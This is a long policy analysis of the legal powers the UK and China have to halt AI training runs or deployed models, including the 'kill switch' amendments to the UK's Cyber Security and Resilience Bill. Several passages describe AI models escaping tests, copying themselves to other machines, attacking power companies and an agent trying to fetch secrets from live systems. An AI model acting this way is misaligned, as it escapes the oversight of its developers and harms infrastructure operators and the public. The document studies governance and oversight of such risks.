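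**A purchase of chips** comes closest to giving ministers the power to halt AI development. If the start-up buys 20,000 AI chips for a data centre in Britain, it becomes the acquirer under the Act because the chips are physical goods. Unlike an outside investment, the purchase makes the dangerous training run possible, so the minister can argue that the risk arises from it. A final order could then forbid the company to use the chips for training above a set amount of computation. Renting capacity from a cloud provider might also count as an acquisition, since the contract gives the developer a right to use the machines.

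No minister appears to have tried this argument, and there are good reasons to doubt it would succeed. Almost every large business buys computers, and Parliament passed the Act to screen investments, not to license what companies do with equipment. The government says in its policy statement that it expects to call in asset purchases only rarely. The statement does not limit the minister's power, but the company would quote it in court. The six-month deadline could also be a problem if officials knew about the purchase from the start but became worried only when the model was half trained.

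**Conditions on an earlier deal** could help if the minister wrote them with AI training in mind. The minister can vary a final order when circumstances change, for instance by tightening a requirement to report large training runs. If the government cleared the deal without conditions, it generally cannot reopen it, because the Act allows only one call-in for each acquisition. The main exception is where false or misleading information affected the original decision.

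In Case B, the same limits would apply to a British model already on sale. In Case C, ministers could examine a foreign developer's purchase of a British company or data centre, but the developer's ordinary sales to British customers would be a weak basis for intervening. On a literal reading, a business subscription might count as gaining control of an asset because it gives the customer a right to use software, but this would be a strained basis for banning a product.

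### Other laws now in force

**Data protection.** The Information Commission, successor to the Information Commissioner's Office, enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. It can issue an enforcement notice forbidding a company to use personal data in a particular way, including for training. A company normally has time to appeal before it must comply, but in an urgent case the notice can take effect after 24 hours. The maximum fine for disobeying is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. After a request from the UK regulator, Meta's pause in June 2024 also covered British users' posts, but the company resumed its plans in Britain that September.

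**Export controls.** Companies need a licence to send listed military and dual-use technology abroad, including electronically. The UK's lists do not appear to name the weights of general-purpose models, but ministers could add them through secondary legislation. Officials can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. Deliberately evading the controls can lead to ten years in prison. The controls would not stop a training run that stayed entirely in Britain, but they could stop DeepMind copying a model from London to Google's machines in the United States. They might also disrupt a project whose engineers and chips were in different countries.

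**Telecoms security.** The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers designate a supplier as a security risk and restrict how public telecoms networks use its equipment or services. In 2022 they used this power to order the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. A network company that disobeys can be fined up to 10% of its turnover. If an AI developer's model were helping to run a mobile network, ministers could designate the developer and order the network company to stop using the model. The developer could still train the model and sell it to everyone else. Ministers have no equivalent power over data centres, though the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let them issue directions to some.

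**Court injunctions.** Within hours, the High Court can order a company to stop an activity, if necessary before hearing the company's side. Anyone who disobeys risks up to two years in prison for contempt of court. The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can ask for an injunction to prevent crime or protect the public. But the court can grant one only if there is an actual or threatened legal wrong, and training a powerful model is not in itself illegal. An injunction would be more realistic against a developer whose test agents were about to break into other companies' computers, because unauthorised access is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The court could stop those tests without stopping the training.

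Copyright owners can also seek injunctions against training that copies their work in the UK. Getty Images made such a claim against Stability AI, the London developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped it during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous model could not rely on a private company to bring such a case, or to continue it if the developer offered to pay for a licence.

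### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute would probably supply much of the evidence for any of these orders, but it cannot issue one. It is a team within government and has no founding statute. It tests models by agreement with their developers, who decide what access to give and when. The institute cannot fine anyone, enter a data centre or compel a company to submit a model. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have gained statutory powers.

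The National Security and Investment Act could partly fill this gap when there is an acquisition to examine. Ministers can demand information they need for their work under the Act, and ignoring the demand is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. They could therefore require the start-up in the earlier example to hand over its test results, which they could then pass to the institute's experts. A final order could also appoint members of the institute to supervise the company's testing. Ministers could not use either power if DeepMind refused access to a model it was training and there was no new deal to examine.

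## Why did the UK reject an AI shutdown power in 2026, and what did it propose instead?

The British government rejected a shutdown power because it thought blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or using it elsewhere, the BBC reported in September 2026. It preferred to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services and to gather information after incidents involving AI agents. The bill does not expressly let ministers stop a training run or switch off a model. Its closest power is to give national-security directions to data-centre operators and other organisations it regulates.

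The government introduced the bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which impose cyber security duties on services such as energy, water and health care. Backbench MPs and peers then tried to add a power over AI that supporters and the press called a "kill switch".

### Alex Sobel's new clause 12

Sobel, a Labour MP, drew up his amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. By early June, 11 other MPs had signed it, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving a Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system "used or deployed" by one. The power would not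 have existed until ministers made those regulations, and they could have chosen not to.

To use the power, a minister needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Somebody or something had compromised the security or operation of a computer system that the bill protects.
2. The use of an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise had a reasonable likelihood of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

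The compromise therefore had to have occurred, but the catastrophe could be a forecast. The AI system also had to be already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to operators of essential services, which excluded a model that only its developer could use.

The regulations would have required data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Before restarting, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The clause set no time limit on a shutdown. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but would not have needed Parliament's approval.

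If an operator broke these requirements, or seemed about to, the regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The clause required written notice, with reasons, after officials had acted, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* said that operators would get as much notice as possible. The operator could then ask the High Court to vary or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation. These rights applied to enforcement by officials, so a company that wanted to contest the minister's original direction would probably have had to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully.

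MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the US directive that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill went to the Lords without the amendment. MPs also rejected a proposed strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

### Lord Clement-Jones's version

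By mid-August Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a revised clause in the Lords. The clause, published in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the power to any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale", whether or not it ran in a British data centre. Companies that deployed such systems would also have had to prepare for a shutdown, and anyone who broke the requirements risked up to two years in prison. Sobel's clause had created an offence without specifying a penalty.

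The trigger was also wider, because it covered a compromise caused by any AI system "operating from data centres". A minister could have acted if a model broke out of a test and attacked a power company, even if the developer had never released it.

When Clement-Jones added the prison terms to the draft, he renumbered the subsections but left some cross-references unchanged, so the duty to give notice referred to the penalties instead of the power to switch systems off. Officials could easily have corrected this if the government had supported the idea, but the government objected. That blocked the amendment, because peers don't vote in Grand Committee and an amendment passes there only if nobody objects. The power does not appear to have entered the bill later.

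### Would a British shutdown achieve anything?

The government's argument is most convincing in Case C, where an American company sells its model in Britain. A minister could switch off copies running in British data centres, but training abroad and attacks from abroad could continue, as they could under a ban on local sales. A shutdown would still help if the harm came from use in Britain, for example if agents built on the model were disrupting the hospitals that had installed them. If the model served those hospitals from a data centre in Virginia, Clement-Jones's clause would have covered it but Sobel's would not. A minister would have struggled to enforce Clement-Jones's clause against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

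In Case B, the result depends on where the British developer runs its model. If it uses only British data centres, shutting them down would cut off customers everywhere. If it also rents machines in Ireland, it could move customers there, unless the minister's order covered the company as well as the data centres.

The argument is weakest in Case A. If Google DeepMind were training a model in Hertfordshire, closing the data centre would interrupt the run. Alphabet might resume it in the United States from a saved copy, but it would lose time and would have to defy the British government openly. Sobel's clause would also have been least useful here, because DeepMind would not yet have made the model available to anyone. Clement-Jones's version would have applied only after the unfinished model had helped to compromise a protected system.

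Some supporters overstated what the amendment would do. It mentioned superintelligent AI only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament, and its definition of superintelligence had no bearing on when a minister could order a shutdown. But Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, told followers on X that the amendment would help if superintelligent AI were "being developed on UK soil", according to Computer Weekly. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggested that the definition could be the first legal definition of superintelligence.

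Miotti argued more generally that Britain is not sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders. This is a good answer to the government. Britain closes unsafe chemical plants even though similar plants stay open abroad, because closing them makes the people living nearby safer. The answer is less complete for AI, because a model developed abroad can harm people in Britain over the internet. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported an industry view that British firms also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

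A shutdown system could itself be dangerous, because an attacker who took over the minister's secure line might be able to turn off data centres that banks and hospitals depend on. A comparable concern came up in the 16 June debate, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), when the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy described the alarm in Norway and Denmark over Chinese-made buses that contained kill switches. The chair was discussing Chinese equipment, not Sobel's clause. Safeguards such as requiring data centre staff to confirm an order could reduce the risk of an attack, but that confirmation would also slow a shutdown.

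The government's position was not entirely consistent either. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. If blocking a model in Britain achieves too little to justify a shutdown power, the same objection applies to restricting access to it. Ministers could reply that keeping a dangerous model away from British users is worthwhile even if the model continues to exist, but supporters of the kill switch were making a similar argument.

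### What the bill requires of data centres

The bill would make a data centre an essential service under the 2018 regulations if it has at least one megawatt of computing capacity, or ten megawatts if a company runs it only for its own use. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips needs slightly more than ten megawatts, counting the rest of the server hardware, so a data centre large enough for a frontier training run would normally qualify.

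Operators would have to manage the risks to their systems and report significant incidents. They would have to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). These reports would cover attacks and failures, so officials would not learn from them that an ordinary training run had begun or what the model could do.

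The bill covers operators of essential services, certain digital services, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. AI developers are not a separate category. Google is covered because of its search engine and cloud business, but that does not extend the rules to DeepMind's research. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a digital service, to find out whether the government thought chatbots were already covered. A regulator might designate a developer as a critical supplier if, say, several hospitals depended on its model. The developer would then have to keep its service secure, but would not need permission to train another model.

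### Directions on national-security grounds

Part 4 of the bill would let a minister direct an organisation with duties under the cyber security rules to take particular steps to protect national security. Hunton gives better monitoring and the separation of high-risk networks as examples. It describes the power as a response to credible cyber threats, so unlike Sobel's clause, the power might be available before any system had been compromised. The bill as introduced set the maximum fine for disobeying at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

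Ministers could keep parts of a direction secret. In committee on 10 February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether someone in Parliament could examine directions the government had redacted, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised that answer again two weeks later, after members had received a letter, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting)* (2026). For a company, the more important check would be judicial review, though the company might not see all the evidence behind the direction.

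To halt DeepMind's run under this power, a minister would have to direct the data centre's operator, which is a regulated person, rather than DeepMind, the developer. If the model were attacking a water company, the minister could reasonably tell the operator to disconnect the machines involved. Ordering the operator to stop the training as well would be harder to justify, because disconnection might already have ended the cyber threat and the operator could say that a complete shutdown was disproportionate. The operator could also argue that Part 4 is for protecting essential services from attack, not for controlling what customers compute, and that the government had rejected an express shutdown power while Parliament was considering the bill.

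The minister would have a stronger case if disconnection were not enough, perhaps because the model had already copied itself to other machines in the building. A direction to turn those machines off would then resemble ordinary cyber defence. Part 4 might therefore support a short shutdown during an attack, but it would be a poor basis for a long pause while experts decided whether it was safe to finish a model.

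In Case C, ministers could direct British hospitals or energy companies to stop using a foreign model. The government also proposed rules on high-risk vendors as part of a package of 64 amendments in the Lords. Lord Holmes, quoted in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, said ministers could set up a scheme requiring companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. This could keep a model out of important services without affecting its other users.

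### The clause on AI agents

The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October, and the Lords reportedly agreed it a week later. The clause lets the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government plans to consult industry and make secondary legislation, which would have to settle many practical details, such as who must provide information and how soon.

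Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller described it more narrowly in *Cyber security* as a power to ask questions after an incident. Miller is chief technology officer of HelmGuard, which monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules.

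The two accounts are compatible if the clause gives ministers wide scope and the regulations later determine how much of it they use. Model developers could then be required to provide information even though the rest of the bill does not regulate them as developers. A demand to OpenAI would be easier to enforce through its London office than through a British court order sent to California.

The phrase "loss of oversight or control" is also unclear. In the Commons debate on the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. When HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found that one had tried to fetch secrets from live systems, though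 the company's defences had stopped it. He thinks that under the bill such a near miss would be reported voluntarily, if at all.

Data centres may face a stricter rule. In August, the bill's definition of a data-centre incident covered events that "could have had" a significant impact, and Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those words. If they stay, an operator could have to report an agent that nearly disabled the data centre's cooling system, but not one that misbehaved harmlessly inside a customer's business.

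Even a power only to obtain information would help officials decide whether to stop a model. The AI Security Institute currently relies on developers to cooperate, and their cooperation can depend on Washington. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reported that President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain had since worked with the White House to keep its access. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments in the Lords to give the institute statutory powers, but they do not appear to have become part of the bill.

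The clause does not appear to let ministers order a shutdown. It would also be of little use in Case A unless something had already gone wrong in the training run, because otherwise there would be no loss of control to investigate.

### When the bill might take effect

As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have received Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns it into an Act. In September, Compliance Hub (2026) expected Royal Assent before the end of the year but little practical effect until around 2028, because so much depends on secondary legislation. Until then, ministers would have only their existing powers.

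Sobel has also introduced a separate bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines these systems by their ability to seriously damage UK security by displacing or disabling the relevant human authorities. It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such systems.

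That bill could apply to DeepMind's training run before any cyber attack happened. But DeepMind would dispute that its unfinished model was, or would become, superintelligent, so the rules on precursors would probably matter more than the ban. It is a private member's bill, and few of these become law without government support.

The prime minister has also reportedly set up a Cabinet committee on AI. It could bring the relevant ministers together quickly in an emergency, but Cabinet committees have no legal powers of their own, so a minister would still need legal authority to act.

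## What do Chinese laws allow the state to stop?

Chinese authorities can suspend an AI service that is open to the public, and in an emergency they can close sites, take over equipment or cut off electricity. No Chinese law expressly lets them stop a training run outside an emergency. The main rules on generative AI exclude models that a company has not offered to the public in mainland China, which leaves a gap for unreleased models, as in the EU. However, China's laws on networks, data and national security are broad enough to cover much of that gap.

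### Who can give an order

The State Council, China's cabinet, directs the ministries and the provincial governments. Below it, several bodies have some power over AI companies.

| Body | Main role | What it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | Directs ministries and provinces | Business activity or regional internet access in an emergency |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Coordinates cyber security and regulates online services | A public AI service, or data processing under security review |
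| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Regulates telecoms and the technology industry | A licensed commercial data centre |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | Hacking, and the use of machines it seizes |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigates espionage and related threats | Conduct that it treats as a threat to state security |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and reviews large investments | A new data centre or a foreign investment |

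The CAC would usually lead in a case involving an AI service. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law makes it responsible for "overall coordination" (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026), while the other agencies supervise companies within their own areas. Communist Party organisations can also instruct both these agencies and companies.

### Case B: DeepSeek's public chatbot

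Suppose people are using DeepSeek's chatbot to break into hospital computers. The rules written for this kind of service are the 2023 measures on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They are binding, despite the word "interim" in the title. Seven agencies issued them, including the CAC, the planning commission and the industry and public security ministries.

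DeepSeek would have to act first. Under Article 14, a provider must warn, restrict or cut off users it finds using its service for illegal activities, and report the matter to the authorities. If the model produces illegal content, the provider must stop the content and correct the model, for example by training it further. Under Article 19, officials can inspect the service and require DeepSeek to explain its training data and algorithms.

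Article 21 of the measures lets regulators suspend a service, but they must first look to the penalties in other laws. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order DeepSeek to correct the problem by a deadline. If DeepSeek refuses, or "the circumstances are serious", they can order it to "suspend the provision of the related services". The measures do not define "serious" or limit how long a suspension lasts, so an agency could suspend the service indefinitely without first issuing a warning.

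A contested suspension could still take a couple of weeks. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a company facing an order to stop its business can normally request a hearing within five working days, and the agency must give at least seven working days' notice. Officials in a hurry would probably treat the order as an emergency measure instead, or persuade DeepSeek to switch off the chatbot voluntarily.

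The CAC can also control a service before its launch. An early draft of the measures would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public, but the final version limits this to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), meaning those that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A popular chatbot easily meets that description, so its provider must apply for an assessment and file details of its algorithms with the CAC.

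Suspending DeepSeek's own chatbot would not stop other companies from running copies of its models. But the measures also apply to companies that supply a model to the public through a programming interface, so regulators could order each Chinese host to stop. Article 20 also lets the CAC have other agencies block services based abroad.

Chinese regulators have suspended AI services, but the published cases are minor. In mid-2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing reportedly ordered a small company to suspend its AI writing tool for 15 days because it had generated prohibited content. In June 2025 the CAC announced that a campaign against AI misuse, begun in April, had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and AI agents. Its targets included unregistered services, face-swapping tools and false information. The total covers removals and other penalties as well as suspensions.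 No agency appears to have publicly ordered a leading Chinese developer to suspend a model because its capabilities were dangerous.

### Case A: DeepSeek's unreleased model

Suppose DeepSeek is training a new model that only its own staff can use. Under Article 2, in the text that AGORA reproduces, the generative AI measures do not apply to companies that develop and use the technology but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. This exclusion expressly covers internal use, so it is clearer than the AI Act about a company's own research tools. It would also cover a model that DeepSeek offered only to customers abroad.

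DeepSeek might not qualify for the exclusion, because it already offers a public chatbot. A strict official could argue that the company has therefore provided services to the public, so the measures apply to all its work. Article 7, which requires providers to carry out pre-training lawfully, would then cover the new model. The more natural reading is that the exclusion applies separately to each model or service, since otherwise a company would lose it for all its research as soon as it released one product. Even on the strict reading, Article 7 deals with matters such as lawful data sources, copyright and consent, and Article 21 lets regulators suspend services but not training.

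#### The Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law covers the building, running and use of networks in mainland China, whether or not they serve the public. The owner or manager of a network counts as a "network operator". A cluster of AI chips is a network of computers, so the law would probably cover DeepSeek and the owner of any data centre it rented.

The law dates from 2016, and its first amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added Article 20, which covers AI. The article mainly promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It also commits the state to stronger "risk monitoring and assessment" of AI, but gives it no power to stop a project.

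Article 58 is more useful. If provincial or national officials find that a network poses "relatively significant security risks", they can summon the head of the company that runs it. The company must then take the measures officials require and "eliminate hidden dangers". Officials do not have to wait for an incident. They could tell DeepSeek that a model able to attack the power grid was a hidden danger, and that the company had to pause training until it had better containment. DeepSeek could reply that the article covers weaknesses in its network, not what it computes there, and the text does not settle which reading is correct.

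The formal penalties are weak. The highest fine for failing to protect a network is 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million at CSET's exchange rate), which a frontier developer could easily afford. It applies only when the consequences are exceptionally severe, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The law also allows regulators to suspend a business or revoke its licence, but only for particular breaches, such as selling uncertified security equipment or failing to check users' identities.

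The police would have stronger grounds to act if DeepSeek's test agents had broken into another company's systems. Article 29 bans intrusion into other people's networks, and the police can detain the individuals responsible for up to 15 days even if the conduct is not a crime. As with an injunction in Britain, this would be a reason to stop the tests rather than the training.

#### Data and national security reviews

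Training a model involves collecting and processing data, so the Data Security Law of 2021 also applies. Regulators can suspend a company's business if it refuses to correct failures in its data security, or if those failures have serious consequences such as a large leak. Article 2 of the State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (regulations on network data security, 2024) covers data processing in mainland China generally, not only public services. An order based on a data breach would have the same weakness as one under the GDPR, because DeepSeek could fix the problem and carry on training.

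A security review could go further. Under rules that took effect in February 2022, the CAC and other agencies can review an online platform's data processing if it "affects or may affect" national security, so a forecast of harm can be enough to start a review. During the review, the company must take the precautions the reviewers require. The CAC used an earlier version of this procedure against the ride-hailing company Didi.

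The CAC could open a review of DeepSeek's training run and require a pause as a precaution. The first stage normally lasts up to 30 working days, or 45 in complex cases. If the agencies disagree, a special procedure normally adds 90 working days and can last longer. A pause through both stages could therefore last about 24 weeks, well beyond the end of a 90-day run.

This is probably the best ordinary power for Case A, but using it that way would stretch the rules, which mainly address the theft or misuse of important data, insecure products and foreign influence over companies that list their shares abroad. To justify a halt, the CAC would have to rely on a broader provision about other dangers to network and data security. The CAC does not appear to have used a review to stop a training run.

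The National Security Law of 2015 is even broader. Article 59 provides for reviews of key technologies, foreign investment and other major activities that affect or may affect national security. A DeepSeek training run could fit that description even if there were no problem with the company's data or network. But the law does not set out a procedure for halting a company's research or a fine for refusing to comply, so an agency would normally need to combine it with a more specific law.

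### When an accident becomes an emergency

China's general emergency statute is the National People's Congress's *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). The current version took effect on 1 November 2024. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents that "occur abruptly and cause or may potentially cause serious social harm". It has no separate category for AI, but Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law requires officials to use emergency legislation when a cyber incident leads to an emergency or an industrial accident.

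Wei (2024), in *Emergency Response Law 2024 Revision Comparison*, reproduces the final text alongside the earlier drafts. Several of its powers would suit a halt:

- After an accident, Article 73 lets the government in charge ban or restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse.
- After a public security incident, Article 74 lets it control buildings, equipment and the supply of electricity in a particular area.
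- If an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy, Article 75 lets the State Council take whatever control measures are necessary.
- Article 76 lets officials requisition equipment and sites needed for the response. The state must pay compensation.

Suppose DeepSeek's engineers are in Hangzhou and its chips are in Inner Mongolia. A saved copy of its new model escapes from a test and enters a power company's control system. Officials could classify this as an accident and stop the training run under Article 73 because continuing it might make the harm worse. Or they could treat it as a public security incident and cut the data centre's electricity. Neither measure requires a legislative vote, and officials could probably act the same day.

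The position is less clear if the model has shown that it can attack power companies but has not escaped. The law allows for harm that has not yet happened, but Articles 73 and 74 apply only after an incident has occurred. British ministers face a similar difficulty, though the Civil Contingencies Act also covers an emergency that is "about to occur". Chinese governments can issue an alert and take precautions before an emergency, but the listed precautions mostly protect possible victims. Officials can close places that the emergency might damage, which covers the power station more clearly than DeepSeek's data centre. They would need a power from another law to stop the source of the danger at this stage.

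The Emergency Response Law also limits what officials can do. Under Article 10, measures must match the likely harm, and where several would work, officials must choose the one that best protects people's and companies' rights. NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024) notes that the original 2007 law already contained general proportionality requirements. A government that activates an emergency response must state how long it expects the response to last, and must end the measures once the threat is under control. But the law sets no maximum duration, whereas British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days.

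Legislators reduced the fines while revising the law. The first draft would have fined companies at least 1 million yuan for violations such as ignoring a known hazard that then caused a relatively serious emergency. In the final version, the fine is normally between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, with a maximum of 1 million yuan (about $150,000). The authorities must also order such a company to suspend its business, which would hurt DeepSeek much more than the fine. If a company disobeys an emergency order, the authorities must first tell it to comply. It faces a penalty under this law only if its disobedience has serious consequences, although criminal law may also apply.

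Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law also lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular region to protect national security or public order. These limits might stop an escaped model from spreading, or prevent engineers in Hangzhou from managing the run. They would not stop chips in one building from training a model over their own internal network.

The constitutional state of emergency goes beyond these powers. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, can declare one for the whole country or for entire provinces, and the State Council can declare one for parts of a province. Article 103 of the Emergency Response Law reserves it for an especially serious emergency that ordinary emergency measures cannot control. The Standing Committee can then authorise measures that existing law does not provide for. Officials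 would hardly need a state of emergency to halt one training run, and China does not appear to have declared one since the term entered the constitution in 2004, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What China has prepared for AI emergencies

The national emergency plan that the Party's Central Committee and the State Council published in February 2025 mentions AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Government bodies are expected to follow the plan, which tells them how to organise themselves. It gives them no new powers over companies, so an order to DeepSeek would still need a basis in one of the laws above.

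The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, warns more directly that people could lose control of advanced AI, and it advises developers to make sure that humans keep the final say. A technical standards committee drew it up under the CAC's guidance. It is not law, and a developer cannot be fined simply for ignoring it. But regulators could cite it as evidence of what a responsible company should have done, or later make parts of it binding.

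The rules on reporting cyber security incidents are binding and took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents rated relatively serious or worse within one hour, and most other companies must do so within four. In the example above, the power company would have one hour and DeepSeek four, compared with 24 hours for a first report under the UK's bill. In an official interview published as Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*, the CAC defined an incident as one that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. A worrying test result would not count if the model had stayed contained, so DeepSeek would not necessarily have to warn officials under these rules before its model escaped.

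Binding rules on human-like AI services followed on 15 July 2026. They cover chatbots that imitate a person and form an emotional relationship with the user. The December 2025 draft, for example, would have required a staff member to take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. Like the 2023 measures, these rules concern services and their users, so they would be of little help with an unreleased research model.

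China still has no general AI law that could close the gap. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) reported that work on a comprehensive law had stalled and that the government preferred a more flexible framework. Compliance Hub says the State Council put new AI legislation on its agenda for 2026, but no general law appears to have passed by early December.

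### Vague wording and overlapping agencies

The vague wording lets officials decide that a risk is "relatively significant", that a danger is "hidden" or that an activity "may affect" national security without meeting a numerical threshold or producing a particular type of test result. The AI Act's computation threshold is far more precise, but it does not come with a clear power to stop training. A Chinese official who wanted to halt DeepSeek's run could probably find a law that arguably allowed it.

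The same flexibility makes it harder to know who should decide. The generative AI measures give responsibility to the departments for internet information, economic planning, education, science, industry, public security, broadcasting and publishing, each within its own area. Some of these departments also promote the industry, so the planning commission might want to protect a data centre it had supported while the CAC wanted to close it. The CAC coordinates the work under the Cybersecurity Law, but that role does not clearly entitle it to overrule a ministry.

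Under the Emergency Response Law, the county government where an emergency happens responds first. It must report to the next level of government, or directly to a higher one if necessary. A county government may know little about AI and depend on the data centre for jobs and tax revenue. In the DeepSeek example, the engineers and the chips are in different provinces, so the case would probably go to the State Council, which is above both provinces. For an especially serious emergency, the premier leads the response and can set up a national command. Without central leadership, DeepSeek might receive conflicting instructions, with the police telling it to keep the machines running to preserve evidence and the CAC telling it to switch them off.

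## How does the Communist Party control Chinese AI firms beyond formal law?

The Communist Party can influence a Chinese AI company through Party members on its staff, small state shareholdings with special rights, state money, control over foreign travel and private warnings from regulators. Almost none of these channels includes a written power to stop a training run. They work because a company that ignores an instruction risks its licences, funding and founders' freedom. In past cases, a share sale, app downloads and chip orders all stopped within about two days of an official instruction. But none of the known cases involved training a model, and officials sometimes took months to decide what they wanted.

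### Party committees

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any workplace with at least three full Party members. In a larger company, this may be a committee. China's Company Law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. By the Party's own count, about 73% of private companies had a Party organisation at the end of 2017.

The powers of a Party organisation inside a company depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the Party chooses the top managers. The organisation has a weaker role in a private company. Under Article 33 of the Party's constitution, it promotes the Party's policies, encourages the company to obey the law and leads the trade union. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, refuse a budget or cancel a project. A private company can write a larger role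 into its articles of association, but Lin and Milhaupt (2021) found in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* that only a small minority of privately owned listed companies had done so.

If the Party wanted DeepSeek to stop a training run, a city or provincial official could call the secretary of the company's Party organisation, who would take the message to Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive. Engineers who belong to the Party must carry out its decisions and could lose their membership if they refused. Liang would have no legal duty to agree, so much would depend on the secretary's standing in the company. At ByteDance, the secretary of the Party committee was also the editor-in-chief, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). That secretary could therefore apply the Party's instructions directly to what the company published. A secretary who worked in human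 resources would have much less influence over a computing cluster.

### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding in a private company, often 1%, that comes with a board seat or other rights. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state bodies taking such stakes to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times investigation republished by NZ Herald.

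The terms at ByteDance are the best documented. In April 2021, three state bodies paid 2 million yuan for 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the group's main Chinese subsidiary. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) identifies them as the state broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the CAC, China's internet regulator. They could nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had supervised online commentary at the CAC. The subsidiary's charter and bylaws gave Wu:

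- a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits
- a vote on the appointment and pay of the group's top three executives
- control of content on the group's media platforms in China, including approval of any change of editor-in-chief
- the right to chair a content safety committee or choose its chair
- the right to have a board meeting held whenever he proposed one

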